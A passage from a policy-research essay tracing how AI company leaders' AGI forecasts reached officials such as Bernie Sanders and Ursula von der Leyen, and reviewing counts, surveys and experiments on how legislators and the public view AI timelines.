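Neither Sanders bill is likely to pass. The Associated Press gave the superintelligence ban little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026), last updated on April 21, listed no cosponsors for the data center bill and no action since the day Sanders introduced it, when it was referred to the commerce committee.

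One senator can introduce a bill without persuading anyone else, so the findings in S. 4214 are evidence about Sanders and his staff but not much evidence about the Senate. No committee had to agree that Suleyman's forecast was credible or decide whether Amodei had called for a pause. A bill with little chance of passing is also partly a message to voters. Quoting a billionaire is useful in that message even if the sponsor distrusts the billionaire, because the sponsor can then say that the people building AI agree with him about what it will do.

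Some of the statements quoted in the bill came too late to have prompted Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centers, which he made in December 2025. Suleyman made his 12-to-18-month forecast in February 2026, and Hassabis and Amodei made their quoted statements about slowing down in January and February 2026. These three statements supported a remedy Sanders had already chosen, as Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect. Amodei's jobs forecast came before Sanders's call and could have contributed to it.

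Other sources could also have influenced Sanders. In his February speech he cited a report he released as the senior minority member of the Senate's health, education and labor committee, which estimated that automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade. He also said that Hinton and others had told him there was a real chance of people losing control to AI, and that researchers he met in California had compared the companies to people building a plane while flying it. Such conversations could easily have affected him more than an executive's essay. The bill includes Hinton's estimate of the risk but not the California researchers' comparison or the committee report, so its findings leave out even some of the evidence Sanders cited publicly.

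The quotations are better evidence of what he expected to persuade people. He had many company statements to choose from and picked predictions about office jobs, offers to slow down and admissions of lost control. He left out the one forecast from his speech that came close to a date for AGI. The defense act, which had to win majorities in both chambers, mentions AGI but quotes nobody. Two bills and one act are too few to establish a pattern, but a sponsor who needs other members' votes has a reason to leave out predictions they might dispute.

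## The European Commission president's 2025 forecast, traced to its sources

A civil liberties group used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask where the president of the European Commission got a forecast about AI, and the Commission cited three chief executives. Sanders's office, by contrast, never had to explain where it found its quotations, so a researcher has to guess the sources from the quotations' dates and wording.

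Political scientists call this kind of work process tracing, which means reconstructing, document by document, how officials came to use a claim. The researcher lists the steps that must have happened if a statement influenced a decision: someone made the statement before the decision, it reached the people who wrote the text, and they used it. The researcher then looks for evidence of each step and asks how likely that evidence would be if the statement had made no difference. A forecast must have come out before a speech to have influenced it, but that timing proves little because so many people publish forecasts. An email in which a speechwriter suggests a sentence and attaches the forecast would be close to proof.

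### The sentence in the budget speech

On May 20, 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference that at the time of the last negotiations on the long-term budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Von der Leyen has led the Commission, the EU's executive, since 2019. The Commission proposes EU laws and the long-term budget, which national governments and the European Parliament then negotiate.

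The official text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), shows that she was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of the current budget in advance, based on plans from 2019 and 2020, and less than 4% was flexible. She gave AI as an example of a change that nobody had planned for, after mentioning the invasion of Ukraine and an earthquake in Croatia and just before turning to storms, floods and heatwaves.

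She gave no source for either date, and it isn't clear whether "we" meant the Commission, the EU's institutions or people in general. "Approach human reasoning" is looser than any of the companies' definitions of AGI, since a system can approach a level for years without reaching it.

The forecast is also an odd fit for von der Leyen's argument. She gave a date for a technical advance, then said it was "simply impossible" to know how far innovation would have gone by the end of the next budget. Her case for flexibility required only that expectations about AI had changed a lot in five years. It would have been just as strong if she had said that experts now disagreed about the date, or if the new forecast later proved wrong.

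### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission what the sentence was based on. Its open letter later called getting the answer a "lengthy process". *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the Commission "eventually provided the sources and quotes".

The reply contained four links to statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. All three run companies that sell either AI models or the chips used to train them.

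The public forecasts that Amodei and Altman had made by then don't fully support "next year". Altman's forecast to the US Senate, twelve days before the speech, extended to January 2029, and Amodei had given 2026 only as the earliest possible date, with 2030 as the latest. Both men were forecasting something more capable than AI that merely approaches human reasoning, so the weaker AI should arrive sooner. On a generous reading, the speechwriter took Amodei's earliest date and applied it to the weaker AI. But von der Leyen said "we expect", while Amodei had only called 2026 possible.

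At least one of the links carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, ICCL's Kris Shrishak argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in public documents, even if staff have checked the output. A Commission spokesperson replied that staff use AI in their daily work, but "there is always human oversight". The Commission's rules forbid staff to "directly replicate" a model's output in public documents, according to The Brussels Times' *Artificial intelligence*. It is debatable whether a pasted link breaks that rule.

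When somebody asked ChatGPT matters more for tracing the forecast. If a speechwriter asked in May, the chatbot helped to supply the forecast. If an official asked after ICCL's request arrived, the links may be sources that the Commission found afterwards for a sentence that came from somewhere else. The tag doesn't show which happened, but dated drafts of the speech or a briefing note from before May 20 would.

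Officials can cite a source that doesn't support their claim. After the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, claimed in a speech that AI boosts patents, apparently relying on a discredited study, the Commission cited a feature article in *Nature*. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, found that the article didn't mention AI's effect on patents. Von der Leyen's forecast has better support, because all three executives had made bold claims about AI. The Commission's reply about her forecast is good evidence that it considered their statements an adequate basis for the sentence, but weaker evidence of what the speechwriter had read.

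### The open letter and the answer

ICCL published the open letter on November 10, 2025. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories, from Europe, the UK and North America. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reported more than 200 a week later. They came from psychology, sociology and ethics as well as computer science.

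The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They argued that by repeating such claims without checking them independently, the Commission damaged its credibility as a source of scientific knowledge and fed a speculative bubble. CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* adds that the Commission both regulates AI and buys it, so its staff need to be able to judge what vendors tell them. The letter asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, evaluate companies' claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

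The request for impartial evidence is reasonable. The Commission could have compared the executives' dates with surveys of AI researchers, or asked its own science advisers. But the signatories also faulted the executives for lacking "empirical evidence and formal proof", a standard the 2050 date would fail too, because nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive.

A spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). The spokesperson said it was saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that planners had to stay flexible instead of relying on predictions five or ten years old. The spokesperson described responsible planning as "preparing for different scenarios" rather than guesswork.

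This fairly explains why the sentence was in the speech, but it doesn't fairly describe what the sentence said. Von der Leyen had described one scenario and said she expected it. The spokesperson was right, though, that "approach human reasoning" does not mean human-level AI, and some accounts had overstated her claim. MLex summarized it as AI reaching human-level reasoning by the next year. Combs described it as a statement about superintelligence, a word that doesn't appear in the speech.

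The signatories' complaint about sourcing doesn't depend on whether the forecast was right. By September 2026, Greg Brockman thought AGI had arrived, a more demanding milestone than the one von der Leyen had forecast. If he is right, her date was roughly correct, but the Commission still took it from people with products to sell.

### The AI Continent plan

Critics say the executives' claims shaped policy as well as a speech. Their main example is the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), in which the Commission said it expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", with AI "matching human capabilities". Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, who researches AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, argue that the plan turns the companies' speculation into policy.

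The Commission adopted the plan on April 9, nearly six weeks before the budget speech, so the speech cannot have caused it. Both could still have drawn on the same executives, but the plan doesn't show whether they did, because the Commission gave no source for its sentence on AGI and no date for AGI's arrival, though it footnoted its count of European AI startups.

That sentence supports the plan's case for "AI gigafactories" and appears in the section on them. These are computing centers with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, compared with up to 25,000 in the EU's best AI supercomputers. In the next paragraph, the Commission wrote that leading the next wave of models would take much more computing power. A reader who expected models to stop improving would find the case much weaker. The Commission mentioned AGI again when it argued for helping European AI companies raise capital.

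However, von der Leyen had already announced the money in February 2025, when she presented the InvestAI program at the Paris summit. The program aimed to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the EU's wish to lead to its 2021 plan for AI, which predates ChatGPT. In *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) thought the new plan showed that the Commission saw the EU as a potential leader in the race to AGI, but that the plan mostly referred back to existing initiatives.

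The day after the Commission released its plan, Shrishak (2025) wrote in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan* that the Commission had favored more data centers and more data since at least 2021. He saw its "wholesale acceptance" of AGI as new. If the Commission wanted the computing power before it adopted the language of AGI, the forecasts may have given it a better argument for what it already intended to do, much as Suleyman's forecast did for Sanders. The Commission also had other arguments, including pandemic supply problems and Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

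Shrishak and Birhane also object to the Commission's later Apply AI strategy, which encourages organizations to consider AI as a solution whenever they make strategic decisions. That may be bad advice, but it doesn't depend on AGI, since a hospital could follow it with the software available in 2025. To show that company forecasts changed either policy, critics would need evidence such as an early draft that planned smaller gigafactories, or an internal note that used AGI to justify a larger sum.

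### The budget

The Commission proposed its budget for 2028 to 2034 in July, two months after the speech. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, von der Leyen called it "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent" and put its size at €2 trillion. She had asked for flexibility in May, before the Commission proposed it, as we would expect if the AI forecast had mattered.

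We would expect the same order of events even if the forecast hadn't influenced the budget. The war in Ukraine, the energy crisis and a series of floods had already used up much of the old budget's flexibility, and von der Leyen spent more of the speech on these reasons than on AI. Her argument still stands without the sentences on AI. The forecast might have affected how much the Commission wanted to spend on AI in particular, but she used it to argue for a budget that could respond to surprises of any kind.

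There is also no final budget to explain yet. Negotiations were still going on in October 2026, when The54, a coalition of European entrepreneurs and scientists, published the open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). They warned that whatever the EU did not secure in this budget would not exist before 2035. If the final version contains more money for AI, a researcher will have to separate the American executives' influence from that of Europeans who lobbied for the same increase.

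### Evian and the 2026 speech

Von der Leyen has since met at least one of the three executives in person. G7 leaders gathered in Evian, France, on June 17, 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported beforehand that Amodei and the heads of other leading AI companies would join them for a working lunch.

Shortly before the summit, US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns. One of them, Mythos, could find and combine unknown security flaws in software, and the EU had been negotiating access for its cybersecurity agency. Von der Leyen told the leaders and Amodei that it was in both US and EU interests that people "can safely use the best AI models", according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026). EU officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

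Her reported remarks were about models that already existed. Amodei may have repeated his forecast over lunch, but the EU had good reason to talk to him whatever he thought about AGI. The meeting is evidence that he had access to EU officials, and of how much Europe depended on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco.

Three months later she relied on the executives openly. In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on September 16, she said that the heads of the leading AI companies had told the EU it was "time to slow down". If the people developing the technology were of that view, she added, "then we should be too". Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, took these quotations from live coverage and traced her phrase "pace the frontier" to the essay Amodei had published four days earlier.

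This case is easier to trace than the 2025 forecast because von der Leyen named her source in the speech, the phrase is distinctive, and the source had appeared shortly before. *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission's summary of her initiatives, includes a promise to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". The Commission could hardly have offered to support such efforts if the industry had not announced any, so Amodei's essay, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the same day, very probably shaped the promise. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the budget speech, although she promised only a meeting, with no date or guest list.

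She also made the industry sound more united than it was. Mark Zuckerberg had argued against a slowdown the day before, saying competition already gives labs a reason to build safely. She was again treating executives as authorities, ten months after more than 200 scholars had asked her not to, though this time she was repeating the executives' advice about what to do rather than a date for AGI.

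Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament gave the idea a mixed reception, and that sceptics pointed out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe. Von der Leyen had partly conceded this. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. In its April 2025 plan, the Commission had wanted gigafactories so that Europe could train such models itself.

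### Why so few cases like this exist

ICCL could ask a precise question because von der Leyen had given a specific date. Most officials are vaguer. Shrishak and Birhane quote Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, as saying that machines now surpass humans in "our intelligence", in a speech that also endorsed Huang. His remark contains no date or figure to ask about, so it would be hard to establish which statement, if any, it was based on.

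Tracing a forecast to its source also requires that records be kept. When someone asked for a text message that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had sent von der Leyen about a trade agreement, the Commission replied in July 2025 that it had searched exhaustively and not found it, according to the European Ombudsman. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman calls on Commission to keep all future SMS exchanges* reported that the Ombudsman found maladministration and asked the Commission to keep such messages for a reasonable period in future. If an executive texts a forecast to a head of government, that message may also be impossible to find later.

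Even when documents exist, getting them takes persistence. A Commission spokesman told The Irish Times (2026) that it releases documents in nearly 80% of cases, but journalists who cover the EU complained that it was increasingly reluctant to share information. ICCL could not have made a comparable request to the US Congress, which is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

The people who make these requests also choose which statements to pursue. Six weeks before von der Leyen's speech, Shrishak had accused the Commission of believing the companies' hype, so he was likely to notice a sentence like hers. Few people would spend months finding the source of a forecast that sounded reasonable to them. The cases that become public will therefore tend to be ones where a critic already suspected poor sourcing, and nobody can tell from them how often officials rely on chief executives.

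## How many officials take up the claim

Two days after the China committee's hearing in June 2025, Abby Babby (2025) wrote in an online forum post, *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, that the "Overton window is rapidly shifting in DC". The Overton window is the range of positions politicians can take without seeming extreme. The post cited Raja Krishnamoorthi's AGI bill, Nathaniel Moran's remarks about automated AI research, and a letter from 250 policymakers opposing a federal ban on state AI laws.

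The hearing and the letter are not much evidence of a shift across Washington. The hearing's transcript lists sixteen members as present, about 3% of Congress, all from a committee that studies competition with China. The policymakers could sign the letter without having any opinion on AGI.

Collections of quotations can establish that some officials talk about AGI, but not how many. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered statements by American and Chinese officials and experts. They found, for example, that four senators had asked committees in 2024 to assess "the likelihood of AGI development". But they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they describe their method as neither systematic nor comprehensive. To estimate the number, a researcher has to start with a full list of officials and judge each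 one by the same rule.

### A review of every member of Congress

An online review from early 2026 covered every member of Congress, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Its author had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant China was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only one. The author plotted the scores against GovTrack's ratings of members' ideology.

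Claude found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The author judged that roughly 20 of the rest took AGI seriously, with no clear split by party. Most members who talked about AI talked about China, and the most conservative were the most likely to talk only about China. The members most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats.

The published list names 21 members and briefly describes each one's views. Counting these descriptions shows a difference between the parties that does not appear in the overall AGI score.

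| Author's description | Democrats | Republicans | Independent (Sanders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes AGI seriously | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Also concerned about safety, at least tentatively | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Mainly or only concerned with winning the AI race | 1 | 6 | 0 |

A company's forecast could therefore convince both parties equally and still push them toward opposite policies, speeding American labs up or slowing them down.

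For some members on the list, the quotations printed beside their names are weak evidence that they belong there. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said that winning "the war for AI" was "as important as the dollar being the reserve currency in the world". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said AI was likely to become "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century". Neither quotation mentions AGI, human-level ability or a date. Either could have come from someone who expected AI to matter about as much as the internet but never to match people across most tasks.

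Guthrie and Burlison may have said more elsewhere, and the author has published all the quotations and model notes so others can check them. But only three of the 20 quotations in the list, those from Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda and Pete Ricketts, use the term AGI. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, described the idea without the term when he predicted "new species" more intelligent than people within our lifetime. The entry for Dan Crenshaw has no quotation, only a note that he recorded a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

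The author checked the post's quotations, spot-checked some of the scores and called the results noisy. A stronger check would be to have two people label a random sample of members without seeing the model's scores, and then report how often they agreed with each other and with the model. If two careful readers couldn't agree on whether Guthrie takes AGI seriously, the model's score for him would mean little. The count could also be too low, because some of the 151 members without quotations may have views on AGI they have never shared publicly.

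The review also measured how seriously members took AGI, regardless of who had persuaded them. None of the quotations in the list repeats a company's predicted date for AGI. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, came closest to citing the industry when she mentioned "experts that were part of creating this technology" who call it a threat to humanity. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that many people in the industry considered AGI very far off, and that he didn't want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously". His concern therefore doesn't seem to come from the industry's forecasts.

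A new review would probably find more members. Sanders, Moran and Ted Lieu were already on the list, but they have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence or to require developers to be able to shut down advanced models. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable that "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Min's website. The article's first examples are more ordinary. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, William Timmons about AI-generated pornography using real people's likenesses, and John McGuire about military AI that refused to take lethal action on moral grounds. None of the three was on the list, but a model that scored them from the headline, which mentions fears of "destruction", might well have added them.

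### Counting mentions, witnesses and bills

Counts of words and witnesses go back much further than the review. The best-known series is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The index's measures have changed over the years. The table draws on the *2021 AI Index Report*, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the latest edition, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

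| Edition | What it counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Mentions of AI in the Congressional Record | 2017–18 | More than three times as many in 2019–20 |
| 2025 | Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries | 1,557 in 2023 | 1,889 in 2024 |
| 2026 | Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 |
| 2026 | Industry's share of those witnesses | 13% in 2017–18 | 37% in 2025 |
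| 2026 | AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 |

All of these figures are for AI in general. The 2026 edition sorts hearing witnesses into 12 subjects, from energy to national security, and neither AGI nor superintelligence is one of them. Much of the legislation also has nothing to do with AGI. The edition's example of a federal AI law from 2025 is the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. Legislators would have had reason to pass it regardless of the labs' AGI forecasts.

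The timing also makes it hard to attribute the changes to AGI forecasts. Mentions in the Congressional Record tripled before ChatGPT existed and before the labs' leaders began to give the dates that officials now quote. The number of witnesses rose sevenfold between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular and the leaders began forecasting more often, so the count can't separate the effects of the two. The number of witnesses then fell by 22% between 2023 and 2025, even though Altman and Anthropic were giving Washington much firmer dates by then. Both 2023 and 2025 were the first year of a two-year Congress, so they are fairly comparable.

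The witness figures are more useful for showing who had the chance to make a forecast. Industry's share of witnesses nearly tripled, while the government's fell from 35% to 10% and academia's from 26% to 15%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although the "other" category, which includes nonprofits and campaign groups, was slightly larger at 38%. The early shares are based on very few people, since only five witnesses appeared in 2017.

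Eight of the 21 witnesses in Leach's study of six Senate hearings, or 38%, represented industry alone, compared with 27% of witnesses at all AI hearings in that Congress. The subcommittee she studied, which heard Altman in 2023, therefore relied on industry witnesses more than Congress as a whole did, so industry may have been less prominent elsewhere than her findings suggest.

A researcher could search for "AGI" or "superintelligence" instead, but a keyword search can both overcount and undercount. A search of the transcript of the China committee's hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025) would count Krishnamoorthi's remark that the rogue army in *The Matrix* was a form of AGI. A search of a transcript of Altman's 2025 Senate hearing would find nothing, although his written testimony gave a date for AGI.

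Searching bill titles is no more reliable. S. 2604, which did not pass, would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Defense Department, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket. The defense act that Congress passed in December 2025 sets up a similar committee, but calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and mentions AGI only in the committee's duties. A title search for AGI would therefore find S. 2604 but miss the law.

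The White House's switch to the term "Super Intelligence" will distort counts of regulations as well as speeches. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the AI regulations that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, so a search for "artificial intelligence" could show a sharp drop in federal activity even if officials kept regulating the same software.

A rising count of AGI mentions would still indicate that the term had become more common in official business, and a researcher could check whether the rise came from many members or from a few who used the term repeatedly. But the count would include members who call AGI a fantasy as well as those who expect it by 2027. To learn whether officials were taking up company forecasts, a researcher would have to read each mention and record whether it included a date, whose date it was, and whether the speaker accepted it.

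### Surveys of officials

Surveys can reach officials who have never spoken about AI in public. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Because the respondents all held local office, their answers may not apply to members of Congress.

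The survey asked officials what AI would do between 2025 and 2050. Across both survey years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, and 62% more innovation in the US. For their own communities, 48% expected fewer jobs and 17% expected more. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

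| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose sharply, and officials became gloomier about the rest of the century. But Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in what officials expected about specific issues such as jobs, surveillance or war. They seem to have become more worried about AI in general without changing their predictions about what it would do.

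Company statements may have contributed to this. The second survey took place around the time of Altman's first testimony and OpenAI's ten-year forecast. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out between the two surveys, and there had been many news stories about both. The questionnaire did not ask when officials expected AGI or what they had read about it. The two samples also contained different people, so nobody can tell whether any individual official changed their mind.

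In a small experiment, Hatz and colleagues asked a random half of the officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might live to 2100, before asking about AI's overall effect until then. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), these officials answered 0.12 points more positively than the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.27, so the difference could easily be chance. The prompt made officials think further ahead without telling them anything about AI. A short AGI timeline differs because it places a large change closer to the present and gives officials a claim to accept or doubt.

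Surveys of state legislators give more direct evidence about the people who write AI laws. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Even a random sample of 129 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and legislators who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't. The answers also date from late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

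The study is more useful on how AI could become a partisan issue. From the survey and case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, Jacobson and colleagues conclude that early AI bills won support from both parties partly because the issue wasn't yet associated with either one. Advocates could choose how to present a bill, for example as an insurance or policing matter, and they avoided areas where the parties already disagreed. Agreement became harder as lobbyists organized and bills moved from studying AI to restricting it. AGI may now be at that early stage. The even split in the review of Congress could reflect how few members have had to vote on AGI, and it might not last once a vote would cost someone money.

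### An experiment on state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, used a field experiment to test how messages affect the legislators who receive them, which surveys and counts cannot show. In a field experiment, researchers randomly vary what reaches people as they go about their normal work. Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021.

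Each office received one of six emails, each combining a theme with a type of content. The theme was either technological competition or ethics. The content was a story, expert information with fact sheets, or, for the control group, basic background on the think tank. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives examples of the stories: growing competition between the US and China, and the arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition software had wrongly identified. Every email also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

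Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, a 34% increase would mean about 13 in 100. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked just as well as expert information, despite the six-point gap. The ethical theme attracted as much interest as the competitive one in both parties. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

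Company forecasts contain both kinds of content the experiment tested, though it did not mention an AGI date. A forecast from the head of a lab is expert information of a sort, and the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a story. The results suggest that either could get a legislator's office to open a link, especially in a state that has not yet dealt with AI. They also suggest that Congress's focus on China isn't inevitable, since state legislators were just as willing to read about ethics when someone sent them material on it.

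Clicking a link doesn't show that a legislator believes a forecast. A staff member may have clicked without telling the legislator, and attending a webinar doesn't commit anyone to supporting a bill. The emails also came from a nonpartisan think tank. An email from Anthropic might get more attention because the company builds the technology, or less because it has its own interests. Legislators might also have welcomed any introduction to AI in 2021, but by 2026 most offices had probably received dozens.

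### A direct test of forecasts

None of these studies randomly varied an AGI forecast, but researchers have already used the methods for doing so on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomized trials in which researchers sent fact sheets about substance use to federal and state policymakers, some with a personal story and some without. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails.

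For AGI, researchers could send four versions of the same short briefing:

- The first would contain no forecast.
- The second would add Amodei's January 2026 forecast of powerful AI, including his hedge that it could take much longer.
- The third would give only his early date, as news reports often did.
- The fourth would give a similar date from a researcher with no ties to a lab.

Comparing the first version with the third would show whether a date makes a difference, and comparing the third with the fourth would show whether it matters that a company leader gave it. Comparing the second with the third would test whether officials notice hedges. If both groups later remembered the same date, that would support Leach's finding that senators drop hedges. Researchers would not need to invent a forecast, but they should tell the third group afterwards what Amodei had added.

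Congress is too small for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

offices, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that respond in the two groups being compared. If 10% responded to the plain briefing and 13% to the one with a date, an effect about as large as Schiff and Schiff's, each group would need about 1,770 offices. Splitting the 535 members of Congress into just two groups would detect the effect only if the date raised the response from 10% to about 18%. The country's state legislators would be just enough for four groups. If only 3% responded to the plain briefing, a similar relative increase would require about 6,450 offices per group, and researchers would have to add local officials or staff.

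Many members of the group without a forecast would already have seen such dates in the news, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more forecast, which is probably smaller than the effect of the first. Legislators in the same chamber also talk to each other, so it would be safer to assign whole chambers rather than individual offices to a version, though this would require a larger sample.

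The choice of outcome matters most. Clicks would show only whether a date attracts attention. Researchers could instead survey legislators afterward about when they expect AGI, and use official records to see which of them sponsored AI bills over the next year. Political scientists working with lobbyists in two state legislatures have already given policy expertise to randomly chosen legislators and used cosponsorship as an outcome. If legislators who saw Amodei's date sponsored more AI bills than those who saw the same briefing without it, that would be evidence of influence in the strict sense, because chance would have decided who saw the date.

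## How the public responds

Nobody seems to have tested how legislators react to different AGI dates, but two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, ran a similar test on the American public in March 2024. The dates made little difference to people's reactions, yet polls find that most Americans are worried about AI and want the government to regulate it more. What people already expected helps explain how both can be true.

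### When people expect AGI

In mid-2023 the typical American gave an earlier date for AGI than the leaders of the companies trying to build it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes the AIMS survey, which questioned nationally representative samples of US adults once in 2021 and twice in 2023. In the last round, of 1,099 people between May and July 2023, the median forecast was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, according to the Sentience Institute, the nonprofit that runs the survey. That May, OpenAI's founders and Demis Hassabis had given timelines of up to ten years.

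The survey did not define any of these terms. Respondents put AGI three years before human-level AI, so some may have taken "general" to mean versatile, which ChatGPT already was. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, cited in TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This suggests that people did not hold the two-year forecast very firmly, because people who expected AGI by the summer of 2025 would have found AI's progress slow.

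Americans expected advanced AI fairly soon even before ChatGPT. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 report that Zhang co-wrote, describes a pilot study in which the median respondent saw a 44% chance of such AI by 2027 and a 62% chance by 2037. AI experts expected it to take longer. Company leaders began making forecasts with specific dates in 2023, so those forecasts can hardly have created the public's expectation.

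Swedes seemed far more skeptical in a survey that asked a more specific question. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 answered between June and October 2024. The question closest to AGI was whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. About 72% said this would never happen, and 13% expected it within ten years. By contrast, 83% expected major medical breakthroughs.

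The wording probably explains much of the gap between the two countries. "All types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, so a person could expect highly capable software and still answer no. Wording affects specialists too. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their own phrasing may have made respondents more skeptical. Oddly, 34% of their respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, more than the 28% who expected AI to do every job. Some may have thought that a machine could escape control without being able to do every job, or they may not have compared the two questions.

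A third survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gave respondents long definitions. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published the survey, which polled 2,000 US adults that autumn. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks and pursues complex goals independently, and "Superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. These correspond roughly to AGI and superintelligence. In the survey, 75% thought expert-level AI would be built and 67% thought superhuman AI would be. Respondents expected superhuman AI to take much longer, and very few said either would never exist.

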